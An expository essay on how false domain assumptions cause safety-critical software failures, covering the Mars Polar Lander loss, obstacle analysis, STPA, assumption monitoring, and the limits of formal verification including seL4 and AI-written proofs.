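The Board does not explain how the clause came to be left out. It may have been easy to overlook because it was the last sentence of an item that was otherwise about sampling rates and processor load. The engineers had intended the restriction to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals, but the text gave no reason for it, so someone copying the requirements could not have known that the landing depended on it.

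The engineers had the software start reading the sensors long before it needed the data, to avoid the sudden changes in processor load that had caused trouble on other missions. In hindsight, the Board thought it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 m.

With the clause, the design assumed that two consecutive touchdown readings in the last 40 m meant the lander had touched down, which was probably true. Leaving the clause out extended this assumption back to before the lander entered the atmosphere, so that it also covered the time when the legs sprang open, although nobody had decided to rely on the stronger assumption.

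Whether the program met its specification depends on how literally the specification is read. The last item in the table does not specify when the two readings must occur, so a program that acts on a pair of readings from a minute earlier literally satisfies it. The Board describes the software as "not properly implemented" in its summary of possible failures, but it is judging the program by what the engineers intended. A tester with only the software specification would have had no grounds to fail the program.

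The missing clause was ambiguous because it did not define "use". The program never shut down the engines above 40 m, so someone who took "use" to mean "act on" could have decided that it complied. Anyone who also counted storing a result as use would have found the error. The Board believed that a test of the clause could have caught the mistake. It was more confident that a unit test (a test of one piece of code on its own) would have caught it if the requirement had explicitly mentioned the signals from the opening legs. That seems right, since a tester who reads about a signal knows to simulate it.

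NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons from past projects, notes that the test plans had the same gap as the specification. No test plan for the software, the subsystems or the whole lander required verification that brief false signals were harmless.

After the accident, Blackburn, Busser and colleagues modeled the touchdown software's requirements and used tools to generate tests from the model (*Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing*, 2001). The tests revealed a potential fault, which suggests that engineers could have found the problem without physically deploying a lander leg. The result is weaker evidence that they would have found it in 1997, because Blackburn and colleagues already knew which part of the software was under suspicion.

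### Who knew about the signal

In the earliest leg tests, two deployments of the development model, engineers monitored the sensors and none signalled touchdown. The engineers then redesigned the springs to push harder, so that the legs would latch more reliably, and in the next test two of the three sensors signalled touchdown. The assumption may therefore have been true of the original legs and become false because engineers improved a different part of the lander.

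On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs again showed the false signals, but nobody recognised their importance. On 30 June engineers formally reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The Board thought this engineer would probably have known about the signals and could have told the programmers.

The Board's report varies in its account of who knew about the signal. It says in one place that the behaviour "was understood", and its chapter on the mechanical systems calls the signal a known characteristic of leg deployment. Elsewhere it says that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. These statements are compatible if only the people who built and tested the legs knew about the signal. In that case, the people who relied on the assumption did not know it was false, although others in the company did.

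The Board suggests that communication may have failed in both directions. The mechanical engineers may not have reported their results in time. They may also not have known how the software detected touchdown. If they didn't know that it stored an early signal, they had little reason to think that a signal lasting a fortieth of a second, a minute before landing, could matter. The Board adds that a systems engineer who did hear about the signals might have thought that the 40 m rule already dealt with them. That would have been a reasonable conclusion, because the system requirements still contained the rule.

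The programmers could perhaps have asked about false signals, which sensors on moving mechanical parts produce quite often, according to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000). But they would have had to suspect a problem first, and the specification described the sensors as either good or bad.

The staff also had little time for such conversations. The project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder. The Board reported that many of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many important technical areas had only one engineer. It thought these conditions had led to a breakdown in communication between groups.

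### Later chances to find the error

On 4 June 1998 engineers opened the legs of the assembled spacecraft while the flight version of the touchdown code was running. This test combined the real legs with the real software, so it could have exposed the fault even if nobody present knew about the false signals. But the sensors were connected incorrectly because of a mistake in a wiring drawing, so none of their signals got through. The engineers found out when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software did not respond.

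After the engineers corrected the wiring, the technicians pushed the footpads again, and this time the software detected touchdown. This showed that the sensors could report a real touchdown, but the false signals came from the springs that opened the legs, and nobody repeated that step. The Board said only that a repeat "might have detected" the problem. Detection would have depended on how long the signals lasted during the repeat, and on someone noticing the flag or continuing the test to the simulated 40 m mark.

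JPL had another chance to find the problem shortly before the landing. After NASA lost a sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it. They included a premature touchdown signal, the failure that the Board later judged most probable.

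The experts then asked whether the design protected against it. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing. Lockheed Martin had described what the software was meant to do, but the program that would run on Mars behaved differently.

An accident during testing exposed the error. An engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown-simulation button too early in a test, noticed the mistake and released it. Later in the test, the software shut down the engines prematurely because the brief press had had the same effect as an opening leg. *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) reports that the problem came to light in January 2000, the month after the loss.

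### How probable the explanation is

The evidence is strong, but it concerns only what the software would have done if the lander had reached its final descent. Harwood reports that the sensors signalled touchdown in four of five tests, and Young said that the lander would have failed in all four. The NASA team concluded that if the lander got as far as using its descent engines, it was almost certainly lost in this way.

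No one can show that the lander got far enough in its descent for a premature shutdown to occur. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, called the evidence for a premature shutdown "compelling", but said that no flight data supported it and other causes remained possible. The Board rated seven kinds of failure as plausible, including a loss of control during the descent and a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive. It roughly estimated the probability of two others among the seven, heat shield damage from a tiny meteoroid and the parachute settling over the lander, at no more than about 1% each.

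Two small probes that travelled with the lander were also lost, although they did not use its touchdown software. A single failure might explain all three losses. For example, if the lander had not separated from the stage that carried them to Mars, the probes would have been trapped too. The Board examined this possibility closely and found no evidence for it, but could not rule it out. The probes also had weaknesses of their own, and engineers had never tested a complete, powered probe in an impact. Photographs from orbit did not settle the question, because the lander would have filled only one or two of the nearly 150 million pixels in an image.

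The data were lacking because the project had deliberately left out a transmitter that would have reported on the descent. To stay within its budget, it spent money only on what directly helped the spacecraft to land safely. The Board considered this defensible for a single mission but not for a programme that intended to land on Mars again. Because the Board could not rule out the other causes, it had to recommend many changes to the 2001 lander besides the touchdown correction, including heating for the fuel lines, further engine tests and a transmitter for the descent. SpaceRef's *NASA Reveals Probable Cause of Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space-2 Mission* reports that NASA then cancelled the 2001 landing.

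## Methods for finding and monitoring domain assumptions

The Mars Polar Lander's programmers were never told about its false touchdown signals, perhaps because one engineer missed a code review. Several methods are meant to make finding such problems depend less on who attends a meeting. Some help engineers search a design for assumptions that might be false, and others help operators notice when an assumption stops being true.

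### Obstacle analysis

In obstacle analysis, engineers suppose that something they rely on is false and work out what could make it false. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) presents the method as part of a wider approach that starts from the goals a system should achieve.

Let A be the goal or assumption in question, and let W be everything else the engineers know about the domain. A condition O is an obstacle to A if

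W ∧ O ⇒ ¬A, and W and O can both be true.

The second part rules out impossible conditions, which would otherwise count as obstacles to everything. The engineers break each obstacle down into more specific causes until people who know the domain can judge how likely and how serious each cause is. They then change the design or the assumption to deal with causes that are both likely and serious.

Van Lamsweerde works this through on the handbrake controller, whose software releases the brake when the engine speed rises. Drivers want the brake to release when they are ready to move off. The argument that the software achieves this has three steps:

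1. The brake releases if and only if the engine speed rises.
2. The engine speed rises if and only if the driver presses the accelerator.
3. The driver presses the accelerator if and only if he or she wants to move off.

If all three statements are true, the brake releases exactly when the driver wants to move off. But the second statement is false if the driver presses the accelerator and the engine speed stays the same, or if the engine speed rises with nobody touching the accelerator. To find examples of the latter, the engineers look through what they know about cars for anything else that raises the engine speed. Van Lamsweerde's list includes the fact that the engine speeds up when the air conditioner starts.

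The obstacle therefore occurs when the air conditioner starts while the driver's foot is off the pedal. The software then releases the brake, as its specification requires, and a car on a slope could roll away. Van Lamsweerde rates this obstacle critical, and very likely on hot summer days. The third statement also has an obstacle, because a driver may press the accelerator without wanting to go anywhere, perhaps to warm up the engine.

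One of his remedies is to release the brake only if the engine speed rises and the air conditioner is not responsible. If the software checks whether the air conditioner is on, the brake will never release by itself on a hot day, and the driver will have to pull away against it. If it checks whether the air conditioner is just starting, the driver will have this problem only when pressing the accelerator at that moment. Either check requires a new input to the computer.

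He also suggests replacing engine speed with a button or voice command for the driver. This removes the assumption about the engine but adds an expectation that drivers will press the button only when they mean to.

Engineers can also make an obstacle rarer or less harmful without eliminating it. For example, they could have the software reapply the brake if the wheels turn while nobody is pressing the accelerator. The air conditioner would still release the brake, but the car would roll a few centimetres instead of down the hill.

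Finding this obstacle required knowing a fact about air conditioning, which seems to have nothing to do with brakes. Jackson advised engineers to study only the subject matter of the problem. Van Lamsweerde uses the example to argue that they sometimes have to look further, but that leaves open how they should know where to stop.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2004), van Lamsweerde describes about 20 industrial projects by a spin-off company from his university, on systems ranging from newspaper production to hospital emergency services. He reports that obstacle analysis made the requirements more robust, and that asking what could go wrong uncovered missing requirements even in projects where lives were not at stake. Medium-sized projects took three to eight person-months. Most customers thought the resulting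 documents were far better than any they had seen. But he does not compare the results with those of a second team using another method, so it is unclear how many of the obstacles an experienced engineer would have found anyway.

### Commands that are unsafe in some situations

Obstacle analysis needs a stated goal or assumption to start from. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the machine's commands instead, so it can reveal assumptions that nobody has written down.

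The engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a parked car that starts to move. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people, with the commands that go one way and the information that comes back. For every command, they ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for the wrong length of time. For the handbrake's release command, the answers might include these:

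| Problem with the release command | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|
| The computer does not give it | The driver tries to clear a railway crossing, and the brake stays on |
| The computer gives it | The air conditioner has just started, and the car is parked on a slope |
| It comes too early or too late | The brake releases on a hill before the engine is pulling, and the car rolls back |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brake only half releases, then drags and overheats |

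Finally, the engineers ask how each of these could happen even if every component works. Often, the controller has wrong information about the world. Here, when the engine speeds up, the computer acts as if the driver wants to leave. At Warsaw, the A320's computer kept the spoilers retracted because its sensors did not show that the aircraft was on the ground.

The analysis produces rules about what the software must not do, such as releasing the brake while the driver's foot is off the accelerator. Leveson notes that industry standards and practices often forbid negative requirements like these. As a result, specifications may describe normal operation well but rarely mention what the software must avoid. The part of the Mars Polar Lander's specification printed in the accident report has this weakness.

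She also argues that older techniques, such as the fault tree, suit hardware that wears out at random and are not very effective against design errors. The lander's history only partly supports this, because JPL's fault tree did include the premature touchdown signal. The experts mistakenly trusted a description of the software, and a team using STPA could have done the same.

A checklist takes less work than either method. The *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, includes questions such as whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input, and whether it gives one if an expected input never arrives. Both are useful, but neither would have exposed the problem at Warsaw or on Mars, where the misleading signals arrived on time and looked normal.

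Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, warn against judging such methods by applying them to famous accidents, as the Warsaw example does. Doing so may show that a technique can detect a type of failure, but not that engineers who used it before the accident, without knowing what to look for, would have found the particular problem.

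### Watching assumptions while the machine is in use

An assumption may be true when engineers check it and become false later. Leveson therefore recommends basing safety indicators on the assumptions. For each important assumption, the organisation decides what sign would show that it is weakening, who will look for that sign and how often, and what they will do if they find it.

The zoo could do this for its turnstile. The design assumes at least 760 ms between one visitor's push and the next, and the software in the earlier example locks the barrier after 700 ms. Suppose a technician times the barrier every month and one month measures 750 ms. The assumption is now false, but nobody can get in free yet, because the barrier still locks 50 ms before the next push is possible. The zoo has time to order a new damper. Counting unpaid entries would reveal the problem only after people had started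 getting in free.

Software can do some of this checking itself. In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed monitoring requirements and the assumptions behind them while a system runs, so that people or the software can respond when the environment changes. The turnstile's computer already receives a signal for every push, so it could report any two pushes less than 760 ms apart. In the earlier example, it would have raised an alert when Ben pushed 500 ms after Ann, but too late to keep him out. On a quiet day with no queue, the worn damper would have produced no alert.

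The software can monitor only what it can observe, and the hospital's heart monitor cannot detect whether a nurse is within earshot. The hospital could add a button for the nurse to press on hearing the buzzer, and have the computer call another ward if nobody presses it within 20 seconds. The machine could then observe the nurse's response, but the hospital would be relying on a new assumption, that nurses do not press the button and then carry on with something else.

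Monitoring also fails if nobody has the job of responding. Leveson describes an example from before the launch of a Titan rocket on 30 April 1999. Someone had entered a wrong constant in the guidance software, which made it report that the rocket was not rolling. A rocket on the launch pad turns with the Earth, so the reading should not have been zero. An engineer at the launch site noticed, left a voicemail for colleagues at Lockheed Martin in Denver, and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. Two engineers in Denver heard the voicemail and phoned the supervisor after he returned, but he could not find the email during the call. When he called back, the engineer who had specified the values had left the office. The Denver engineers never spoke to the engineer who had noticed the problem. On launch day the software still reported zero, and nobody was responsible for checking it. The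 rocket lost control and left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit.

The error was a wrong number in a file rather than a false belief about the world, but an alert about a false assumption could get lost in the same way.

Engineers who receive an alert have to know which parts of the design it affects. Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, propose recording each assumption with links to the design decisions that rely on it. If an assumption changes, engineers can follow the links and re-analyse those decisions instead of the whole system. Such links would have helped on Ariane 5, where nothing in the source code connected the unprotected variable to the trajectory.

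Leveson and Weiss describe how the company United Space Alliance tried to use aircraft GPS receivers in spacecraft. It expected to need little adaptation or testing, but both took far more time and money than planned. Some design problems did not show up in flights lasting minutes or hours but could appear on much longer space missions. The receivers' documentation explained how they worked but often not why they worked that way, and it left out the assumptions that held only near the ground.

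### Declaring where a machine may operate

Developers of automated vehicles limit their assumptions by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. The domain might cover certain mapped streets, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, with no snow. The Ariane board similarly asked for every critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits.

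If D stands for the declared conditions, the developers no longer have to show that W is true on every road. They have to show that

D ⇒ W,

and that the vehicle drives itself only when D is true.

Either part can fail. Suppose W includes the assumption that the camera can see the colour of a traffic light. A vehicle on a mapped street in dry weather and daylight satisfies every declared condition, but a low sun behind the traffic light may still blind the camera. The developers would have to recognise this problem before they could add the position of the sun to D.

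To stay inside D, the vehicle must also detect when it is leaving. It can check its position and speed fairly easily but may have trouble telling wet snow from rain. When conditions change during a journey, the vehicle must either hand over to a person or bring itself to a safe stop. Designers who choose a handover rely on that person to react promptly to an unexpected alert, as Boeing did with MCAS.

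### How common these errors are

The best-known figures come from *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993). Lutz examined 387 errors found in software testing for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft and classed 209 of them (54%) as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

The safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, while the less dangerous ones came more often from the design phase. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors in which people had failed to recognise what the software needed to do. When the fault lay in an interface, it came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between the developers and another team, often the systems engineers, rather than among the developers. Lutz also found that 73% of errors involving a wrong condition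 or limit were safety-related, which is a reason to take care over numbers like the turnstile's 760 ms.

Testers found all of these errors before they could do harm in flight, so the figures cover only errors that good testing catches. But NASA (2013) found a similar pattern in a later review, tracing most of 130 root causes of software problems to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface rather than coding errors.

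Leveson compared five spacecraft losses and interruptions, including Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander, in which errors were not caught. In every case, one engineering group lacked information it needed from another. In most cases, the components worked as specified, but their combined behaviour was disastrous. It is harder to say whether the components worked as specified on the Mars Climate Orbiter, whose ground software supplied thruster data in English units when the navigators expected metric ones. The official investigation blamed programmers for not following the interface specification, but according to another account, JPL never specified the units. Leveson chose the five cases because they had gone wrong, so her comparison cannot show how many successful missions had the same communication problems.

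Estimates of the share of errors that come from requirements vary widely. Johnson and Holloway cite figures of 40% from a British review of control-system incidents, 24% from a study of more than 1,000 bug reports, and 8% from a study of more than 16,000. They attribute the gap between the last two mainly to the classification systems, because one had nine broad categories and the other several dozen. They are also sceptical of a figure of "over 90%" for safety-critical failures, which Ladkin had attributed to a JPL study that had "become folklore".

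They also object to the reasoning behind some of these classifications. After an accident, it is easy to argue that the requirements must have been inadequate because the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, but that reasoning makes nearly every accident a requirements error.

Prokop's more recent survey, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, has a similar weakness. It covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace. She attributed 40% to missing code, including code for situations nobody had anticipated, and only 18% (16% elsewhere in the paper) to traditional programming errors. She classified an incident as missing code if adding some code could have averted the problem. She decided that Ariane 5 did not meet this test, even though a few lines to protect the conversion would probably have kept both guidance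 units running.

The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. Lutz's comparison is more persuasive because she classified dangerous and less dangerous errors from the same projects by the same method, and the dangerous ones more often involved requirements.

### What the lists leave out

None of these methods can show that a list of assumptions is complete. A search for obstacles can use only the facts that someone has put into W. For the handbrake, engineers could prove that they had dealt with every cause of a rise in engine speed if they assumed that the accelerator and the air conditioner were the only causes. But that is itself a domain assumption, and it is false for the many engines that idle faster when cold.

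Some of the missing facts are hard to collect. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 75 papers on using domain knowledge and notes that this knowledge is often tacit, part of people's expertise and an organisation's routines. Researchers are exploring the use of AI to extract such knowledge from existing data. A language model that read a project's files might well connect a test report with a line in a specification, or point out that cold engines idle faster. It could not report a local habit that nobody had described, such as nurses on one ward taking their breaks together.

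Other facts about the domain emerge only once the system is in use. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied 189 critical problems reported after the launch of seven spacecraft. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of them, and 11 of those changes involved a new requirement. Seven of these requirements dealt with rare events, such as debris that interfered with a spacecraft's ability to work out its position. The other four compensated for hardware failures or limitations.

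In all 11 cases, the engineers were adding a requirement for a situation that the original requirements had not covered, rather than correcting a wrong one. Lutz and Mikulski found it difficult to see how a better process before launch could have prevented these changes. Their count probably leaves out the worst gaps, because engineers cannot send new software to a lost spacecraft.

Practitioners reply that they do not need a complete list if they focus on where the harm would be greatest. Van Lamsweerde's method ranks obstacles by likelihood and severity for this reason, and Lutz and Mikulski think that exploring rare scenarios is worth the effort on critical systems. But a team can rank only the obstacles it has thought of, and it may rank those wrongly. For example, Boeing considered a false activation of MCAS but rated it two grades below catastrophic.

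A safe fallback can help even when nobody foresaw the cause of a problem. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a spacecraft's automatic protection is mainly meant to put the spacecraft in a safe state in which it can still receive commands. This gives engineers on Earth time to investigate. In six of the cases that Lutz and Mikulski studied, an unexpected event triggered this kind of response, which limited the damage and revealed a gap in the requirements. The engineers then added a requirement to prevent a repeat.

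Switching to a fallback requires detecting the problem first. In 85% of the incidents Prokop studied, the software produced wrong output, which is harder to detect than no output. She judged that restarting the computer would have helped in only 4 of the 55. A backup can also share the weakness of the system it replaces, as on Ariane 5. Johnson and Holloway describe an airliner that lost one engine in October 2002 after both channels of its electronic controller failed. The crew landed safely on the other engine. About three weeks later, on the same aircraft, that engine also lost power, apparently for much the same reasons.

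Fallbacks also rest on assumptions. The solar observatory SOHO had an emergency mode that turned it back towards the Sun, and its operators had twice recovered it from this mode. In Leveson's account, those successes made them overconfident. In June 1998 they made mistakes during another recovery, lost contact with the spacecraft, and took about four months to restore it fully.

There are also moments when no safe state exists. JPL's description of fault protection makes an exception for "critical event periods". A lander 40 m above Mars cannot shut down and wait for instructions from Earth, so its engineers must find the false assumptions before it gets there.

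## What a formal proof does and does not say about the world

Engineers sometimes try to prove that a system has no mistakes when discovering one in use would be unacceptable. In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by rules that a computer can check, and the result can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. In the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists argued about how much such a proof shows about the world outside the computer. The argument became more practical in 2026, when AI systems began to write these proofs for widely used software.

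### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the radar at the American missile warning station in Thule, Greenland, detected the rising Moon, and the station reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the station was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They did not recommend a counter-attack.

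Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opened *The limits of correctness* (1985) with this story. He wrote that the station's designers had not predicted that the Moon would reflect their signals. This kind of error can easily occur with pulsed radar, which calculates an object's distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. A pulse takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and by then the radar has sent many more. A computer that matches each echo with the latest pulse will place the Moon thousands of kilometres away instead of hundreds of thousands.

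Suppose the specification for such a computer says to raise the alarm whenever strong echoes appear to come from within missile range. The domain assumption is that only missiles produce such echoes. A programmer could prove that the software meets this specification, and the alarm would still go off when the rising moon produced them.

Smith was writing when the US Defense Department was funding research on program verification and people were discussing systems that would launch missiles automatically on a warning. He argued that proving all the programs in such a system correct would not rule out a catastrophic accident. Even if a program has been proved correct, he wrote, "you cannot be sure that it will do what you intend".

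His reason was that every program works with a model, a simplified description that picks out a few features of the world and ignores the rest. The warning station's model included missiles but left out the Moon. Designers have to simplify, since nobody can describe everything. But this means that two relationships have to be right, one between the program and the model and the other between the model and the world. Logicians have a well-developed theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith thought that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

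One of Smith's examples is a milk delivery service. Its specification might call for one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, and the program would set out how to find that route. A proof can show that the program finds the shortest route on the map, but not that the map is up to date, so the driver may still be sent to a bridge that closed the day before. Smith wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correct" for this result, because they had proved only that two descriptions agreed.

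He also pointed out that computers act as well as calculate. A general can ignore a poor forecast, as the officers at Thule did. A computer connected to a launcher uses the model to decide whether to fire, but the missile flies through the real world.

Smith's argument refutes the claim that a proved program must be safe. It is a weaker argument against the usefulness of proofs, because engineers can improve the model. Once they knew about lunar echoes, they could add the Moon to the warning system's model and prove that the new program ignores those echoes. But somebody has to think of the Moon first, and engineers face the same difficulty with any list of assumptions.

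### The program and the physical computer

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that people use the word "program" for two different things. It can mean a text with a logical structure, which a mathematician can reason about as conclusively as about a theorem in geometry, or a cause that makes a physical computer do something. Whether a particular computer will carry out the text as written depends on its circuits, its power supply and the software that translates the text into machine instructions. People can learn about these only from experience, so no proof settles even how the physical machine will behave.

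In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor made small errors in some divisions. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374. A program that did this division would have printed the wrong answer even with a sound proof that it divided the right numbers at the right moment.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, calling it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Defenders of verification objected that they had never claimed certainty about hardware. Despite the harsh language, both sides could accept that the program will behave as specified if the computer works as the proof assumes. Fetzer was right that people who call software "proven correct" usually leave out that condition.

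Fetzer's argument also affects the division of work between buyer and seller described by Gunter and colleagues. The seller has to show that the program and its computer together meet the specification. If he is right, the seller can prove this only about an idealised computer, and must rely on tests and experience for the physical one.

### A wall between the program and the world

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra did not deny that a program could be correct and still not be what anyone wanted, but he thought people should treat correctness and desirability as separate problems. In a 1989 passage that Jackson quotes in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Dijkstra describes a formal specification as a "logical 'firewall'" between the two. The "pleasantness problem" is whether we would like to have an engine that meets the specification, and the "correctness problem" is how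 to design one that meets it. Dijkstra recommended psychology and experiment for the first and the manipulation of symbols for the second.

Jackson replied that the wall doesn't hold even for simple mathematical programs. Nobody could write a program to print the first thousand prime numbers without knowing what a prime number is, and a specification depends on that unstated knowledge. This objection seems weak, because Dijkstra could define prime numbers in the specification, since they are as formal as programs are.

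Jackson's point about software that controls physical things is more convincing. Two programs that exchange no data can still affect each other through the world. For example, one program might heat a hospital room while another opens the windows when the room is stuffy or hot. The heater warms the room, the windows open, the room cools, and the heater runs harder. A specification for either program that ignored the room would miss this loop. Jackson concludes that it is "simply impossible" to write an intelligible formal specification that cleanly separates the behaviour of the software from the behaviour of the world.

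This is a striking conclusion from someone whose work with Zave had shown how to derive a specification that mentions only what the machine shares with the world. The zoo's turnstile helps reconcile the two positions. A programmer can prove that the code follows the turnstile's table of rules without having heard of hydraulic damping. But the table has no rule for when pushes exceed payments, and a programmer who knew that dampers wear out would probably have asked for one.

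### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Its developers announced in 2009 that they had a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. Their *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the proof to apply to a real computer.

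| Assumption | Something that could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | A programming error in those lines |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state | An error before the kernel begins its normal work |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A faulty chip, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory |
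| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Stale data left in a cache |
| Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | A network card that overwrites part of the kernel |
| For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak | A program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The assumption about devices shows how a correct proof can fail to apply. The kernel stops ordinary programs from touching its memory by having the processor check every address they use. Some devices bypass that check and copy data directly into memory because this is faster. If a faulty driver tells a disk controller to put a file at an address the kernel is using, the kernel reads back values it never wrote. Each line of its code still does what the specification requires, but the proof assumes that only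 the processor changes memory. The developers therefore say that drivers for such devices also need verification.

The confidentiality assumption is unusual because the developers know that it is false. Their model leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out that an attacker could learn confidential information by measuring delays. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to the channels in the model.

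seL4's developers do not regard the list as a weakness. Someone who wants to trust the kernel can inspect a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The list can also get shorter. The original proof relied on the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output. In 2026 researchers proved properties of another small kernel, xv6, using a model that included its assembly code and devices that write directly to memory. Even so, the seL4 developers accept that there will always be "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world", and that people must check these by other means.

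This is a good answer to Smith and Fetzer, because it turns a general doubt into a list of specific questions for engineers. But nearly everything on the list concerns the computer itself. If an aircraft maker ran braking software on seL4, the kernel's proof would help show that no other program could corrupt the braking software, but the maker would still need to find out whether wheels always spin on a wet runway.

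### Where verified systems go wrong

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) groups the bugs by cause.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| The unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
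| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that check or build the proof | 2 |

They found no errors in the communication protocols that the developers had verified. The 11 bugs in the connecting layer came mostly from false assumptions about the environment. In one system, the verified code relied on receiving each message only once, but real networks sometimes deliver a packet twice, and the duplicates could break the consistency that the developers had proved. One of the tool errors was that the build program could treat a prover crash as a success.

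These were three research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but developers of cryptographic software describe a similar pattern. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that, over a decade, bugs repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and interface code, while large verified components stayed free of them. Developers and users often found these bugs through ordinary testing and review.

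People who rely on such a library may find the distinction unhelpful. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the response to a bug in libcrux, a library of verified cryptography. The bug was in an unverified layer that gives the rest of the code access to special processor instructions, and it made the library produce wrong outputs. Symbolic Software argued that the difference between a bug in that layer and a bug in the library mattered for marketing but not to anyone whose system was affected. It also complained that users heard about the problem only through a security advisory that most developers would never see.

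Both descriptions of libcrux can be accurate. The proofs kept errors out of the code they covered, but users' requirement applied to the whole library. A phrase such as "formally verified" makes it easy to confuse the verified part with the whole. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and a partner had verified all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation was done correctly. Gunton later reviewed what the announcement covered. The proofs established strong properties for certain parts of the system, but they had known limitations, and people had since discovered further gaps.

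### Proofs written by AI

Most of these gaps could now shrink if cost were the only obstacle. Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

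The starting point was a set of fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and watch for a crash. Developers had already written these for the libraries, and Google runs them continuously. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs and still miss the one that an attacker finds. Claude replaced the random trials with a statement about all of them:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally when it runs on x.

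"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed check that the programmers wrote into the test. Claude proved statements of this kind for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. A small, well-established program called the Rocq kernel then checked each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion. OpenNET also reports 600,000 lines per program, which would make about 143 million for 239 programs, closer to the lower total.

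Trying to prove these statements also exposed errors, because a proof fails where the code has a bug. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text files.

The proofs cover programs running one thread at a time, with all their code in a single file, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. OpenNET points out that this leaves out problems caused by several threads running together, by code that a program loads as it runs, and by faulty hardware. Most phones and laptops don't have RISC-V processors, so they run different machine code. An error in a library's source code would usually show up on every processor, so the proofs are good evidence about the versions people use, but the theorem covers only the RISC-V version.

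The property is also narrow. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square would never crash, and it would satisfy the statement unless the test checked the picture. Users want to see their photographs without letting an attacker into the phone, and the proof covers only one route that an attacker might take.

Smith said there was no theory of the relationship between a model and the world, and in another part of the project the team examined that relationship by testing. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. The proof could not show that CPython really behaves that way, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements turned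 out to be known edge cases.

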